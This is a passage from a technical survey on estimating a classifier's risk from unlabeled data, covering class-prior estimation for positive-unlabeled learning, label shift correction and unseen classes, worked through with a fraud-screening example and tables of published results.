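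That assumption also determines the prior, because the prior is the average probability over the pool. For the three kinds of payments it is 0.10 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.56 = 0.20. The method therefore needs no separate estimate of the prior, but it makes the same kind of assumption about the data. In tests on three standard data sets, it beat the unbiased and non-negative estimators, which used estimated priors, in almost every comparison. With the exact prior, the non-negative estimator improved but still did slightly worse than the method.

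### Positives hidden among the negatives

The evaluator's data do put an upper bound on the prior. The screen flags 25% of all payments, and the frauds it flags are 0.85π of all payments, so π is at most 0.25/0.85 = 0.294. This is why a prior of 0.30 gave a negative share of false alarms. Dividing any other group's share of the pool by its share of the known frauds also gives an upper bound. For the clear payments this is 0.10/0.50 = 0.20, and for the mixed ones 0.18/0.50 = 0.36. The lowest such ratio over all possible groups is the largest share of positives the pool could contain.

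Nothing in the data supplies a floor. For any δ between 0 and π, the pool can be written in two ways:

p = πp₊ + (1 − π)p₋ = (π − δ)p₊ + (1 − π + δ)p₋′,

where p₋′ = [(1 − π)p₋ + δp₊]/(1 − π + δ). In the second version a portion δ of the positives hides inside the negative class. The evaluator sees p and p₊, which are identical in both, and as Scott, Blanchard and Handy (2013) note in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, we cannot decide between the two without direct knowledge of the negatives. The relabeling that earlier raised the screen's risk to 0.18 is the case δ = 0.10. Even with unlimited data, then, the evaluator would know only that the prior lies between 0 and 0.20, and hence that the risk lies between 0.11 and 0.25.

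*Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) addresses this problem in a setting where only ordinary cases are labeled and the novelties are mixed into the unlabeled data. It assumes irreducibility, which for PU data means that the negative distribution is not itself a mixture containing the positive distribution. The prior then equals the largest proportion of positives consistent with the unlabeled data, which can be determined from the data.

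Irreducibility holds for the three kinds of payments because no legitimate payment looks clear. Suppose instead that 250 of the legitimate payments previously counted as ordinary look clear.

| Kind | Share of known frauds | Share of pool | Ratio | Share of pool with 250 lookalikes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50% | 10% | 0.20 | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| Mixed | 50% | 18% | 0.36 | 18% | 0.36 |
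| Ordinary | 0% | 72% | none | 69.5% | none |

The legitimate class now contains 250 clear and at least 250 mixed payments, and those 500 look exactly like a sample of frauds. They are 6.25% of its 8,000 members. In general, if a share b of the negatives could pass as positives, the maximum proportion is

π + (1 − π)b,

here 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.0625 = 0.25. If the screen's two rates stayed the same, the evaluator would put its risk at 0.075. She cannot check for such lookalikes, because that would take a sample of legitimate payments.

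Sanderson and Scott (2013), in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*, consider the assumption reasonable for many classification problems, including handwritten digits, where some examples are too clear to mistake for any other digit. It can hold even when every input is possible in both classes. For example, two normal distributions with different means satisfy it if the positives are at least as spread out as the negatives. It fails if the positives are less spread out. If frauds, the positives, had scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and legitimate payments had scores with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, an estimator with unlimited data would give a prior of 0.41 instead of the true 0.20.

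*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted et al., 2023) describes three fields where irreducibility probably fails. Background radiation covers all the energies that a source such as cesium-137 emits, so no reading is certain to come from the source. A few facts about a customer never make a purchase certain. And if people underreport a health condition everywhere, no one's characteristics guarantee that they will report it.

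The estimator of Blanchard and colleagues converges to the right prior for any irreducible pair of distributions, but it can do so arbitrarily slowly, and no estimator avoids this in the worst case. The ratio may reach its minimum only in groups so rare that a sample contains almost none of their members. A guaranteed rate requires a stronger assumption, such as an anchor set, which is a group that contains some share of the positives and no negatives. With an anchor set, the error shrinks in proportion to √(log n/n), where n is the size of the smaller sample (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*).

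### Kernel embedding

The estimator of Blanchard and colleagues was computationally infeasible. *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari, 2016) gave the first practical algorithm with a guarantee. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are, to represent each case as a point in a high-dimensional space and each distribution as the average of its points.

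For a trial prior κ, the algorithm subtracts κ times the positives' average from the pool's average and divides by 1 − κ. The remainder should be the average of the negatives. If κ is at most the maximum proportion, the remainder is a possible average of real cases, so it lies in the region that the data points span. If κ is larger, the remainder lies outside that region. For the three kinds of payments, subtracting with a trial prior of 0.30 would leave clear payments with a share of 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05. The algorithm measures the distance from the remainder to the region and looks for the κ at which this distance starts to rise. Its two versions, KM1 and KM2, differ in how steep a rise they require. Under a separability condition, which is again stronger than irreducibility, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

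On small data sets this was often a large improvement. With 3,200 cases from a standard waveform data set, KM2 had an average error of 0.012, compared with 0.102 for Elkan and Noto's method. But with 3,200 cases of mushroom data, KM2's error was 0.067, compared with 0.035 for Elkan and Noto's method and 0.023 for a third method, AlphaMax.

### Best-bin estimation

Kernel methods work poorly on images and text, which have thousands of dimensions. One remedy is to replace each case by a single score. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* proves that this preserves the prior if the score ranks cases by their probability of being a known positive rather than a member of the pool, even if the score is not calibrated. In *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021) showed that a much weaker condition is enough. Their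 best-bin estimation requires only a pure bin, meaning a threshold above which there are some positives and no negatives.

1. Train a classifier to separate known positives from the pool, holding out some of both.
2. Score the held-out cases. For each threshold, find the share of the positives, s₊, and the share of the pool, s_U, that reach it.
3. Divide s_U by s₊. This is the ceiling on the prior that the bin above the threshold supplies.
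4. Add an allowance for sampling error, (1 + γ)/s₊ × [√(ln(4/δ)/2n_u) + √(ln(4/δ)/2n_p)], where δ is an accepted chance of failure and γ a small constant. Choose the threshold with the lowest total.
5. Report the ratio at that threshold, without the allowance.

The allowance prevents the method from choosing a tiny bin whose ratio is low by chance. Any fixed score will do, so the fraud evaluator could use the screen's own score. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, and the class means are far enough apart to give the screen its rates of 0.85 and 0.10.

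| Known frauds above the threshold | Pool above the threshold | Ratio | Standard deviation of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 25% | 0.294 | 0.008 |
| 50% | 10.8% | 0.216 | 0.012 |
| 20% | 4.1% | 0.203 | 0.023 |
| 5% | 1.0% | 0.201 | 0.048 |

A higher threshold excludes more of the legitimate payments but leaves fewer frauds to count. With δ = 0.1, the rule selects a threshold that about two-thirds of the frauds reach and returns a prior of about 0.24. The evaluator would report a risk of about 0.08 instead of 0.11. With 100 times as much data of both kinds, the estimated prior would be about 0.21, so its error would fall from 0.04 to 0.01. That is a factor of four, whereas a rate of 1/√n would give a factor of ten. Garg and colleagues guarantee the 1/√n rate only if there is a pure bin, which overlapping normal distributions never produce.

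Their full method, (TED)ⁿ, alternates between estimating the prior and training the classifier. After each estimate, it removes that share of the pool, choosing the cases that look most positive, and trains for one pass with the rest as negatives. This stops the network from memorizing hidden positives as negatives and makes the top bin purer. The table gives absolute errors at a true prior of 0.5.

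| Data and network | Elkan–Noto | KM2 | Best bin | (TED)ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five classes against five, ResNet | 0.192 | 0.168 | 0.091 | 0.026 |
| The same, simple network | 0.372 | 0.168 | 0.177 | 0.225 |
| CIFAR-10, dogs against cats, ResNet | 0.226 | 0.331 | 0.176 | 0.078 |
| MNIST, digits 0–4 against 5–9 | 0.080 | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.003 |
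| IMDb film reviews, BERT | 0.120 | – | 0.011 | 0.008 |

The gains are if anything understated, because Garg and colleagues used labeled data to choose the best point to stop training for the Elkan–Noto and best-bin columns, which a user with PU data could not do. But the method depends on a network that can separate the classes. With the simple network on CIFAR-10, the error of 0.225 would make the estimated prior nearly useless. On the same task with the ResNet, (TED)ⁿ reached 82.7% accuracy without knowing the prior, while the non-negative estimator reached 77.2% with the true prior.

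### When irreducibility fails

Yao and colleagues proposed regrouping, which changes the problem so that irreducibility holds. They select a small group of cases that look strongly positive and count its negatives as positives. In the example with 250 lookalikes, the group consists of the clear payments. With the lookalikes counted as frauds, every clear payment counts as a fraud, and the maximum proportion becomes 2,250/10,000 = 0.225. This is still too high, but the error is half as large as before.

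The evaluator cannot pick out the lookalikes, so the algorithm uses an approximation. It trains a classifier to separate the known positives from the pool, copies the 10% of the pool that looks most like the known positives into the positive sample, and then runs an existing estimator. Yao and colleagues tested it on nine standard data sets with 800 to 3,200 cases. The table gives average absolute errors.

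| Estimator | Original | With regrouping |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaMax | 0.116 | 0.100 |
| KM2 | 0.117 | 0.111 |
| KM1 | 0.146 | 0.121 |
| ROC-curve method | 0.157 | 0.136 |
| Elkan–Noto | 0.311 | 0.297 |

Regrouping reduced every average error, though sometimes only slightly. In theory, it does no harm when irreducibility holds, but copying a fixed 10% can increase the error. On the data set where KM2 was already most accurate, its error with 3,200 cases rose from 0.018 to 0.030. Even the lowest average error, 0.100, would shift the fraud screen's estimated risk by 0.07.

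Zhu and colleagues instead use outside knowledge. They prove that the prior is identifiable if we know the highest probability of being positive within some group of cases, because the prior equals that probability times the lowest ratio in the group. If an audit finds that 80% of clear payments are frauds, the prior is 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20, the correct value. In practice, their algorithm keeps each clear payment in the pool with probability 0.80, keeps all the others, runs any existing estimator on what remains, and multiplies the result by the share of the pool it kept. A cautious upper limit on the probability also helps. Using 90% instead of 80% gives 0.225, which is closer to 0.20 than the uncorrected 0.25.

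Auditing 100 clear payments would give the evaluator an estimate of the prior with a standard deviation of about 0.015, including the sampling error in the ratio. She would need to label about 700 random payments to match that. Zhu and colleagues report that their method was more accurate than the standard estimators and than regrouping. However, someone must find the outside knowledge for each application, and they doubt that any single procedure would work for all of them.

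### Since 2024

Recent estimators mostly replace irreducibility with other assumptions or reuse an old prior. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) assumes that two parts of the input are independent within each class. For example, a payment's amount and device might be independent among frauds and also among legitimate payments. Subtracting the right share of positives from the pool leaves only negatives, in which the two parts are independent, whereas subtracting too few leaves a mixture in which they are usually correlated. Requiring independence among the remaining examples gives a quadratic equation in the prior, and the resulting estimate is consistent.

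Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre (2025), in *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data*, estimate the prior of a new pool from known positives and an older pool. In the kernel's space, the distance between a pool's average and the positives' average is proportional to 1 − π. If 20% of last year's payments were frauds and this year's pool lies 1.125 times as far from the frauds, this year's prior is 1 − 0.80 × 1.125 = 0.10. The method has a computable error bound, and it matched or beat its competitors on artificial and real data. It requires the old prior as an input, because the distances give only the ratio of the two values of 1 − π. A user who has labeled examples of both classes can instead estimate the new prior from a classifier's measured error rates.

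Much current work adopts earlier estimators. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) draws on Blanchard and colleagues and on a method by du Plessis and colleagues that fits a scaled copy of the positives' distribution to the pool. A plain fit overestimates the share of positives; the usual squared-error version gives 0.26 for the three kinds of payments. Du Plessis and colleagues rule out any scale at which the copy exceeds the pool anywhere, which lowers the estimate to 0.20. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) assumes a known prior and refers readers without one to methods from 2015, 2016 and 2021. Accuracy still depends heavily on the data. (TED)ⁿ had errors under 0.01 on the most easily separated images and text, but every estimator had an average error of 0.1 or more on the ordinary tabular data that Yao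 and colleagues used. For the fraud screen, errors of these sizes would put the risk estimate off by less than 0.007 and by 0.07 or more, respectively.

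## From 2018: test data with different class proportions

The fraud evaluator had no confirmed legitimate payments, so she had to assume a class prior or estimate it from known frauds and an unlabeled pool. Many evaluators still have labeled examples of every class from training, and doubt only whether the class proportions are the same today. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a pneumonia classifier trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients had the disease. For months it flags about 0.1% of X-rays, and then in January it flags 5%. The classifier is the same, so the patients must have changed, but nobody has labeled the January X-rays. Under label shift, the old labeled data and the new unlabeled data together determine the new prevalence and the classifier's new risk.

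### Solving for all the classes at once

Suppose the fraud evaluator has an audited random sample of 2,000 payments from last year that was not used to train the screen. Of these payments, 400 are frauds. The screen flags 340 of the frauds and 160 of the legitimate payments. Dividing each count by 2,000 gives the confusion matrix, which lists the share of the sample in each combination of predicted and true class.

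| | Fraud | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Passed | 0.03 | 0.72 |

This month the screen flags 40% of 10,000 new payments, up from 25%. Let the weight of a class be its share now divided by its share last year. Under label shift, if frauds have become twice as common, then so have caught frauds and missed frauds. The new shares of flagged and passed payments must therefore satisfy

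0.17 w₁ + 0.08 w₀ = 0.40,

0.03 w₁ + 0.72 w₀ = 0.60,

where w₁ is the weight of frauds and w₀ that of legitimate payments. The solution is w₁ = 2 and w₀ = 0.75, so frauds are now 2 × 0.20 = 40% of payments. Applying the same weights to the two kinds of mistake gives the new risk, 2 × 0.03 + 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.12.

With two classes this is Rogan and Gladen's correction in another form. Lipton and colleagues call the general method black-box shift estimation, because it needs only the classifier's predictions. Let C be the confusion matrix, with Cᵢⱼ the share of labeled cases that the classifier assigns to class i and that belong to class j, and let q be the list of predicted shares in the new data. Then

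q = Cw, so w = C⁻¹q,

and the error rate on the new data is

R = Σⱼ wⱼ × (share of labeled cases that belong to class j and are misclassified).

For any other loss, the evaluator multiplies each labeled case's loss by the weight of its class and takes the average.

Suppose a second classifier distinguishes legitimate payments from two kinds of fraud. The first three columns of numbers give the share of each class that receives each prediction.

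| Prediction | Legitimate | Stolen card | Account takeover | Share of new payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Stolen card | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Account takeover | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Only class shares of 60% legitimate, 30% stolen card and 10% account takeover produce the last column. The risk is 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.16.

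Besides label shift, the method requires that every class in the new data also appear in the labeled data and that C be invertible. If the classifier treated stolen cards and account takeovers alike, their columns in C would be identical and the data could determine only their combined proportion. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging such classes. If a class is so rare that the classifier never predicts it, they suggest averaging the predicted probabilities instead of counting predictions, which may make C invertible.

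Label shift also limits how much the risk can change. The screen misses 15% of frauds and flags 10% of legitimate payments, so its risk is 0.10 + 0.05π, which stays between 0.10 and 0.15 for any fraud share π. An error of 0.01 in the prior changes the estimated risk by 0.0005, compared with 0.007 when the evaluator had only positive and unlabeled data. With last year's 2,000 labels and this month's 10,000 unlabeled payments, the risk estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.0087, roughly what labeling 1,400 of the new payments would give. The 400 labeled frauds contribute about three-quarters of the variance, the 1,600 labeled legitimate payments most of the rest, and the unlabeled payments almost none. If the audit had covered 1,000 frauds and 1,000 legitimate payments, the standard deviation would have been 0.0072. Lipton and colleagues advise building a labeled set with equal classes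 when the future class proportions are unknown.

### When the classifier barely separates the classes

The prior can be much harder to estimate than the risk. If 40% of payments are fraudulent, a weak screen that flags 55% of frauds and 45% of legitimate payments flags 49% of all payments. If 50% happen to be flagged in a sample, the estimated prior is (0.50 − 0.45)/0.10 = 0.50, so an error of 0.01 in the flagged share becomes an error of 0.10 in the prior. With the original screen, the same error would move the estimate only from 0.40 to 0.413. Even when the error rates are known exactly, scoring 10,000 unlabeled payments with the weak screen gives an estimate of the prior only about as precise as 100 labels would, compared with about 5,600 labels for the original screen.

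The weak screen's risk is 0.45 at any prior because it is wrong equally often on both classes. But the estimated prior causes errors when the evaluator uses it for other calculations, such as another classifier's risk. A classifier that catches 95% of frauds and flags 25% of legitimate payments has a risk of 0.17 at the true prior of 0.40, but she would calculate 0.15.

Lipton and colleagues proved a bound on the error for any number of classes k. With n labeled and m unlabeled cases, and with high probability,

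‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m),

where c is a constant and σ is the smallest singular value of C. This number measures how visible the least visible change in the class mix is. For each possible change in the weights, divide the size of the resulting change in the predicted shares by the size of the change in the weights; σ is the smallest such ratio. If it is near zero, some large change in the mix barely affects the predictions, and noise of the same size looks like that change. For a perfect classifier, σ equals the share of the rarest class in the labeled data, here 0.20. For the original screen it is 0.165 and for the weak one 0.027, which makes the bound about 37 times larger. A classifier that cannot tell two classes apart has σ = 0. Since σ depends only on labeled data, Lipton and colleagues suggest choosing, from several classifiers, the one with the largest value.

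The bound is a poor estimate of the actual error. It applies only when n exceeds 80 log n/σ², which is about 30,000 labeled payments for the original screen and 1.5 million for the weak one. Even at that minimum, with the constant from the proof, it allows an error as large as the weights. Yet with only 2,000 labels, the standard deviation of the prior estimated with the original screen is about 0.013.

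### Shrinking the weights

Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, dealt with the instability by shrinking the estimated change toward zero. They write each weight as 1 + θ, so that θ = 0 means no change, and choose the θ that minimizes

‖Cθ − (q − C1)‖ + Δ‖θ‖,

where C1 is the list of predicted shares in the old data and Δ is a penalty on large changes, which reflects the sampling error in C. They then set the weight to 1 + λθ, with λ between 0 and 1. Their error bound has no minimum sample size.

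Their rule for λ is to trust the estimated weights fully once the unlabeled sample is larger than about

1/[θ²ₘₐₓ (σ − 1/√n)²],

where θₘₐₓ is the largest change expected, and otherwise to ignore them. This leaves out constants and logarithms. For a rise in fraud from 20% to 40%, with 2,000 labels, the threshold is about 46 unlabeled payments with the original screen and 38,000 with the weak one. For a rise from 20% to 22%, it is 4,600 even with the original screen, because a correction for a small change can easily add more error than it removes.

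In their experiments on handwritten digits, with 1,000 labeled images, ignoring the weights gave the most accurate retrained classifier when there were very few unlabeled images. Partial weights did best with 10 to 500 unlabeled images, and full weights did best with more than 1,000. In practice, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues set the penalty at a hundredth of its theoretical value because this worked better, which weakens the guarantee. They also found cases where training without any weights beat both their method and the unregularized one.

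When used to score a classifier, shrinkage pulls the estimated risk toward its old value. With λ = 0.5, the evaluator's weights would be 1.5 and 0.875 and her risk estimate would be 0.115, halfway between last year's risk and this month's.

### Using the probabilities

A confusion matrix counts a payment with a 0.51 probability of fraud the same as one with 0.99. The iterative method of Saerens and colleagues uses the probabilities themselves, but they need to be calibrated. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) found in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that the kind of calibration affects how well the method works.

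The standard method, temperature scaling, divides all of a network's raw scores by one number, fitted on held-out labeled data. This softens overconfident predictions, but it can leave the average probability of a class too high or too low. Bias-corrected temperature scaling also adds a constant to each class's score. Suppose the screen's model gives an average fraud probability of 0.23 on held-out data in which 20% of payments are frauds. If the iterative method started from a prior of 0.20, its estimate would rise to 0.23 and then higher, although the class proportions have not changed. Alexandari and colleagues proved that, with enough data and no shift, the estimate stays at its starting value only if that value is the average predicted probability, here 0.23, so they use that average as the old prior.

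The table gives the median squared errors of their estimated weights when a few classes dominate the new data. CIFAR-100 contains photographs from 100 classes. The confusion-matrix methods here use averaged probabilities.

| Data | Calibration | Maximum likelihood | Confusion matrix | Regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8,000 cases | none | 0.0080 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| | temperature | 0.0069 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
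| | bias-corrected | 0.0002 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 cases | none | 1.72 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| | temperature | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| | bias-corrected | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Maximum likelihood is the best of the three methods after calibration with bias correction, but the worst by a wide margin without calibration. Its lead depends on a large shift in class proportions. When the proportions in CIFAR-100 changed only slightly, the regularized weights had the lower error, 0.073 against 0.088.

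Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, explained why calibration matters so much. Suppose a classifier trained on equal classes is right on 84% of the cases in each class but always gives its answer a probability of 0.95. If 10% of the new cases are positive, it labels 22.8% of them positive, and maximum likelihood estimates the prior as (0.228 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.198, almost double the true value. With the correct probability of 0.84, the estimate is (0.228 − 0.16)/0.68 = 0.10, matching the confusion-matrix estimate.

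That agreement holds more generally. Garg and colleagues showed that counting predictions in a confusion matrix is a coarse form of calibration that gives every case with the same predicted class the same probabilities. They proved that maximum likelihood is consistent if the classifier's full vector of predicted probabilities is calibrated and its probability-based confusion matrix is invertible. The error comes partly from the finite unlabeled sample, a part that shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, and partly from miscalibration, which only labeled data can reduce.

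In their experiments, maximum likelihood had a squared error 2 to 10 times lower than the confusion-matrix method. When they gave it the coarse confusion-matrix probabilities instead, it did about as well as that method, so the advantage came from the finer probabilities, not the likelihood. The fraud evaluator's labeled sample limits how much of this advantage she can get, because too fine a calibration overfits.

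### Updating one case at a time

In 2026 researchers were still trying to outperform the bias-corrected likelihood method. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) first count the predicted classes of the new cases that the classifier is most confident about. They then take the remaining cases in order of decreasing confidence, correct each one's probabilities using the class proportions counted so far, assign the most likely class and add it to the count. Finally, they repeat the correction for every case and count the classes again.

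On CIFAR-10 with 2,500 labeled cases, bias-corrected calibration and an extreme shift, the new method's squared error in the weights was 0.0021, compared with 0.0032 for maximum likelihood and 0.0047 for regularized weights. Without calibration, the new method's error rose to 0.0126, and the lowest error was 0.0039, from regularized weights computed from predicted classes instead of probabilities. Counting predictions without any correction gave an error of 0.0501.

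The method needs an accurate classifier because it counts each example as entirely one class. In the earlier pool of 10,000 payments, 1,000 were clear frauds and another 1,000 frauds were among the 1,800 mixed payments. The mixed payments all get the same probabilities, so they all get the same label, and the final count must be either 10% or 28% fraud, although the true share is 20%. Maximum likelihood with exact probabilities would return 20%. Fraudulent and legitimate payments overlap in this way, while images of ten distinct kinds of object rarely do.

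Better weights also do not guarantee better decisions. Alexandari and colleagues reported that correcting the probabilities with the estimated mix raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about 24 percentage points under extreme shift. On CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, however, Zhang and colleagues found a slight gain in accuracy under extreme shift and no significant difference under milder shift. The share of each class that the classifier recognized, averaged over classes, fell markedly under extreme shift, because favoring the common classes means missing more examples of the rare ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that present methods of adapting a classifier to a new mix do not reliably help.

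### Confidence intervals

A single estimate of the weights doesn't show how uncertain it is, and ignoring that uncertainty can cause errors in later steps. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, built prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to contain the true one 90% of the time. With 100 labeled and 100 unlabeled cases, sets built from estimated weights contained the true label well under 90% of the time, although the weight estimates were right on average.

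Their remedy begins with an interval for each entry of the confusion matrix and each predicted share. The true weights must be compatible with some matrix and some shares inside those intervals. Li and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to

C_high w ≥ q_low, C_low w ≤ q_high, w ≥ 0,

where the subscripts mark the upper and lower ends of the intervals. These conditions are linear, so standard software can find the smallest and largest possible value of each weight. If all the starting intervals hold together with probability 95%, so do the results, at any sample size.

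For the fraud screen, with last year's 2,000 labels and this month's 10,000 payments, the weight of frauds lies between about 1.6 and 2.5. A conventional large-sample interval would run from 1.8 to 2.2, so the guaranteed interval is roughly twice as wide. If last year's prior was exactly 0.20, fraud is now between 32% and 50% of payments. If the screen's error rates are also exact, the risk is between 0.116 and 0.125, so even a wide interval for the prior gives a narrow one for the risk.

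The earlier method for getting such a guarantee inverted the matrix step by step with intervals in place of numbers, and the intervals widened at every step. Li and colleagues proved that their intervals are never wider than the older ones. On synthetic data with 200 classes or more, the older intervals were typically about 1,900 times as wide. For 500 classes, the new method took 1.7 seconds and the old one took 0.26 seconds.

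They also tested it on street photographs, with labeled images from Singapore and unlabeled ones from Boston. Even with the true class weights, the prediction sets contained the right label less than 90% of the time, which suggests that objects look different in the two cities. Sets based on the confidence regions stayed above 90% because their extra width made up for part of the departure from label shift. Li and colleagues note that this extra width shrinks as the sample grows, and their guarantee requires exact label shift.

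Large-sample methods are designed to give narrower intervals instead. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) starts with a rough guess at the ratio between the new and old label distributions and refines it in stages. Its 95% intervals were the narrowest in the paper's comparison. There, one competing method estimated the quantity of interest at 5.5, while the others gave about 4.1, and its interval barely overlapped theirs.

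### When the mix keeps changing

Payments arrive every day, and the share of frauds may be different each time. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (2021) showed that the expected zero-one loss can still be estimated without bias from each unlabeled batch. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, extended this to surrogate losses. Under label shift the average loss on each class stays fixed, so the risk on day t is

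Rₜ = Σₖ πₜₖ Rₖ,

where Rₖ is the average loss on class k, measured once on the old labeled data, and πₜₖ is that class's share on day t, estimated by inverting the confusion matrix.

The estimate is unbiased even for a batch of one payment. If the screen flags the payment, the estimated prior is (1 − 0.10)/0.75 = 1.20; if not, it is (0 − 0.10)/0.75 = −0.133. Neither value is a possible share of fraud, but when 40% of payments are fraudulent, the screen flags 40% of all payments, and the average estimate is 0.40 × 1.20 − 0.60 × 0.133 = 0.40.

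Cutting negative estimates off at zero would bias them. On days with 100 payments and no fraud, the estimated prior has a standard deviation of 0.04, so about half the estimates fall below zero. With the cut, the average estimate would be 1.6% fraud. Lipton and colleagues make this cut when they retrain a classifier, because a negative weight would reward the classifier for mistakes. Bai and colleagues keep the negative values. This can make the training objective non-convex on a given day, but its expected value is still convex, which is enough for their proofs. The estimate is exactly unbiased only if the old labeled data give the confusion matrix and the average losses exactly. Otherwise the bias is at most of order 1/√n.

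Estimates from single days are noisy, so an evaluator may prefer to pool several days. With 100 payments a day and 40% fraud, the standard deviation of the estimated prior is 0.065 for one day, 0.029 for five days and 0.021 for ten. But if fraud is rising by one percentage point a day, a five-day average lags by 2 points and a ten-day average by 4.5. The typical errors from noise and lag together are 0.065, 0.035 and 0.050, so five days is the best of the three. The right window depends on how fast the share of fraud is changing, which the evaluator doesn't know beforehand.

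Bai and colleagues face the same problem in training, where they don't know how large a step to take each day. They run several copies of the classifier with different step sizes and average them, giving more weight to copies with a lower total estimated risk so far. They guarantee that the gap per day between this average and each day's best classifier is at most a constant times the cube root of the average daily change in the class shares. Halving the bound therefore requires the class shares to change eight times more slowly. The table gives average error rates in percent on synthetic data over 10,000 rounds, with 100 unlabeled cases in each.

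| Method | Slow change | Square wave | Sine wave | Fast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updating | 7.87 | 7.87 | 7.34 | 7.79 |
| One step size | 5.35 | 6.17 | 6.37 | 5.46 |
| Several step sizes | 5.44 | 4.27 | 5.75 | 4.04 |

Running several copies helped most when the class proportions changed abruptly. When they changed slowly, one of the 2021 methods did better than either, with an error of 4.70%.

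*Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation* (2024) points out that the daily estimate may be biased if the model has already learned from the batch used to score it. If a screen retrains on Monday's payments, an evaluator should therefore estimate its risk from Tuesday's payments.

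## From 2020: test data containing classes never seen in training

Label shift methods assume that every class in the new data also appears in the labeled data. A new kind of fraud breaks that assumption because it appears in the evaluator's unlabeled payments but not in her labeled ones. Zhang and colleagues showed that she can still estimate a classifier's risk by subtracting the known classes from the unlabeled data.

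### The class shift condition

Their assumption, the class shift condition, is that the test distribution is a mixture of the known classes, distributed as in training, and classes never seen in training:

P_test = θ P_known + (1 − θ) P_new,

where θ is the share of test cases that belong to known classes. All the unseen classes count as one class, "new", because nobody has labels to tell them apart. The classifier can assign a case to any known class or call it new.

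The risk has one part from each side of the mixture. Writing E_known, E_new and E_test for averages over the three distributions,

R = θ E_known[ℓ(f(X), Y)] + (1 − θ) E_new[ℓ(f(X), new)].

Labeled data give the first part. The second comes from the same subtraction as in the PU risk estimator:

(1 − θ) E_new[ℓ(f(X), new)] = E_test[ℓ(f(X), new)] − θ E_known[ℓ(f(X), new)].

Substituting this into the risk gives

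R = θ E_known[ℓ(f(X), Y) − ℓ(f(X), new)] + E_test[ℓ(f(X), new)].

Replacing the population averages with sample averages gives an unbiased estimate for any classifier fixed in advance. Zhang and colleagues derived the formula for one family of training losses. Shu, He and colleagues (2023), in *A Generalized Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes*, proved that it holds for any loss, including the zero-one loss.

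Suppose a classifier sorts payments into "legitimate", "stolen-card fraud" and "new". This month, fraudsters have started a scam that tricks customers into sending the money themselves. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the scam make up 30% of this month's payments, so θ = 0.7. The classifier misclassifies 9% of last year's labeled payments, including 5% that it calls "new". It calls 30% of this month's payments "new".

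| Share of this month's payments | Called new | Right known class | Wrong known class | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes | 0.035 | 0.637 | 0.028 | 0.70 |
| The new scam | 0.265 | none | 0.035 | 0.30 |

The classifier calls 0.30 of all payments new. Known payments make up 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 of the total, and the other 0.30 − 0.035 = 0.265 are detected scams. The scam is also 0.30 of all payments, so the classifier misses 0.30 − 0.265 = 0.035. Errors on known classes add 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.063, so the risk is 0.063 + 0.035 = 0.098. The formula also gives 0.7 × (0.09 − 0.95) + 0.70 = 0.098.

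PU learning is the case with a single known class. The known frauds belong to that class, and the legitimate payments belong to the "new" one. The share θ is then the class prior π, and the formula becomes the PU risk estimator.

With 2,000 labeled payments from last year and 10,000 unlabeled ones from this month, the estimate for the three-way classifier has a standard deviation of about 0.0087. Labeling about 1,200 of this month's payments at random would give the same precision. As with PU data, a wrong mixture share θ can add more error than sampling noise, since an error of 0.01 in θ moves the estimate by 0.0086.

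### When the known classes change in proportion too

The class shift condition requires the known classes to keep their relative proportions. Zhang and colleagues also give a generalized condition, in which each known class k has its own share θₖ of the test data and only the class-conditional distributions stay fixed. The risk is then

R = Σₖ θₖ Eₖ[ℓ(f(X), k) − ℓ(f(X), new)] + E_test[ℓ(f(X), new)],

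where Eₖ is the average over class k.

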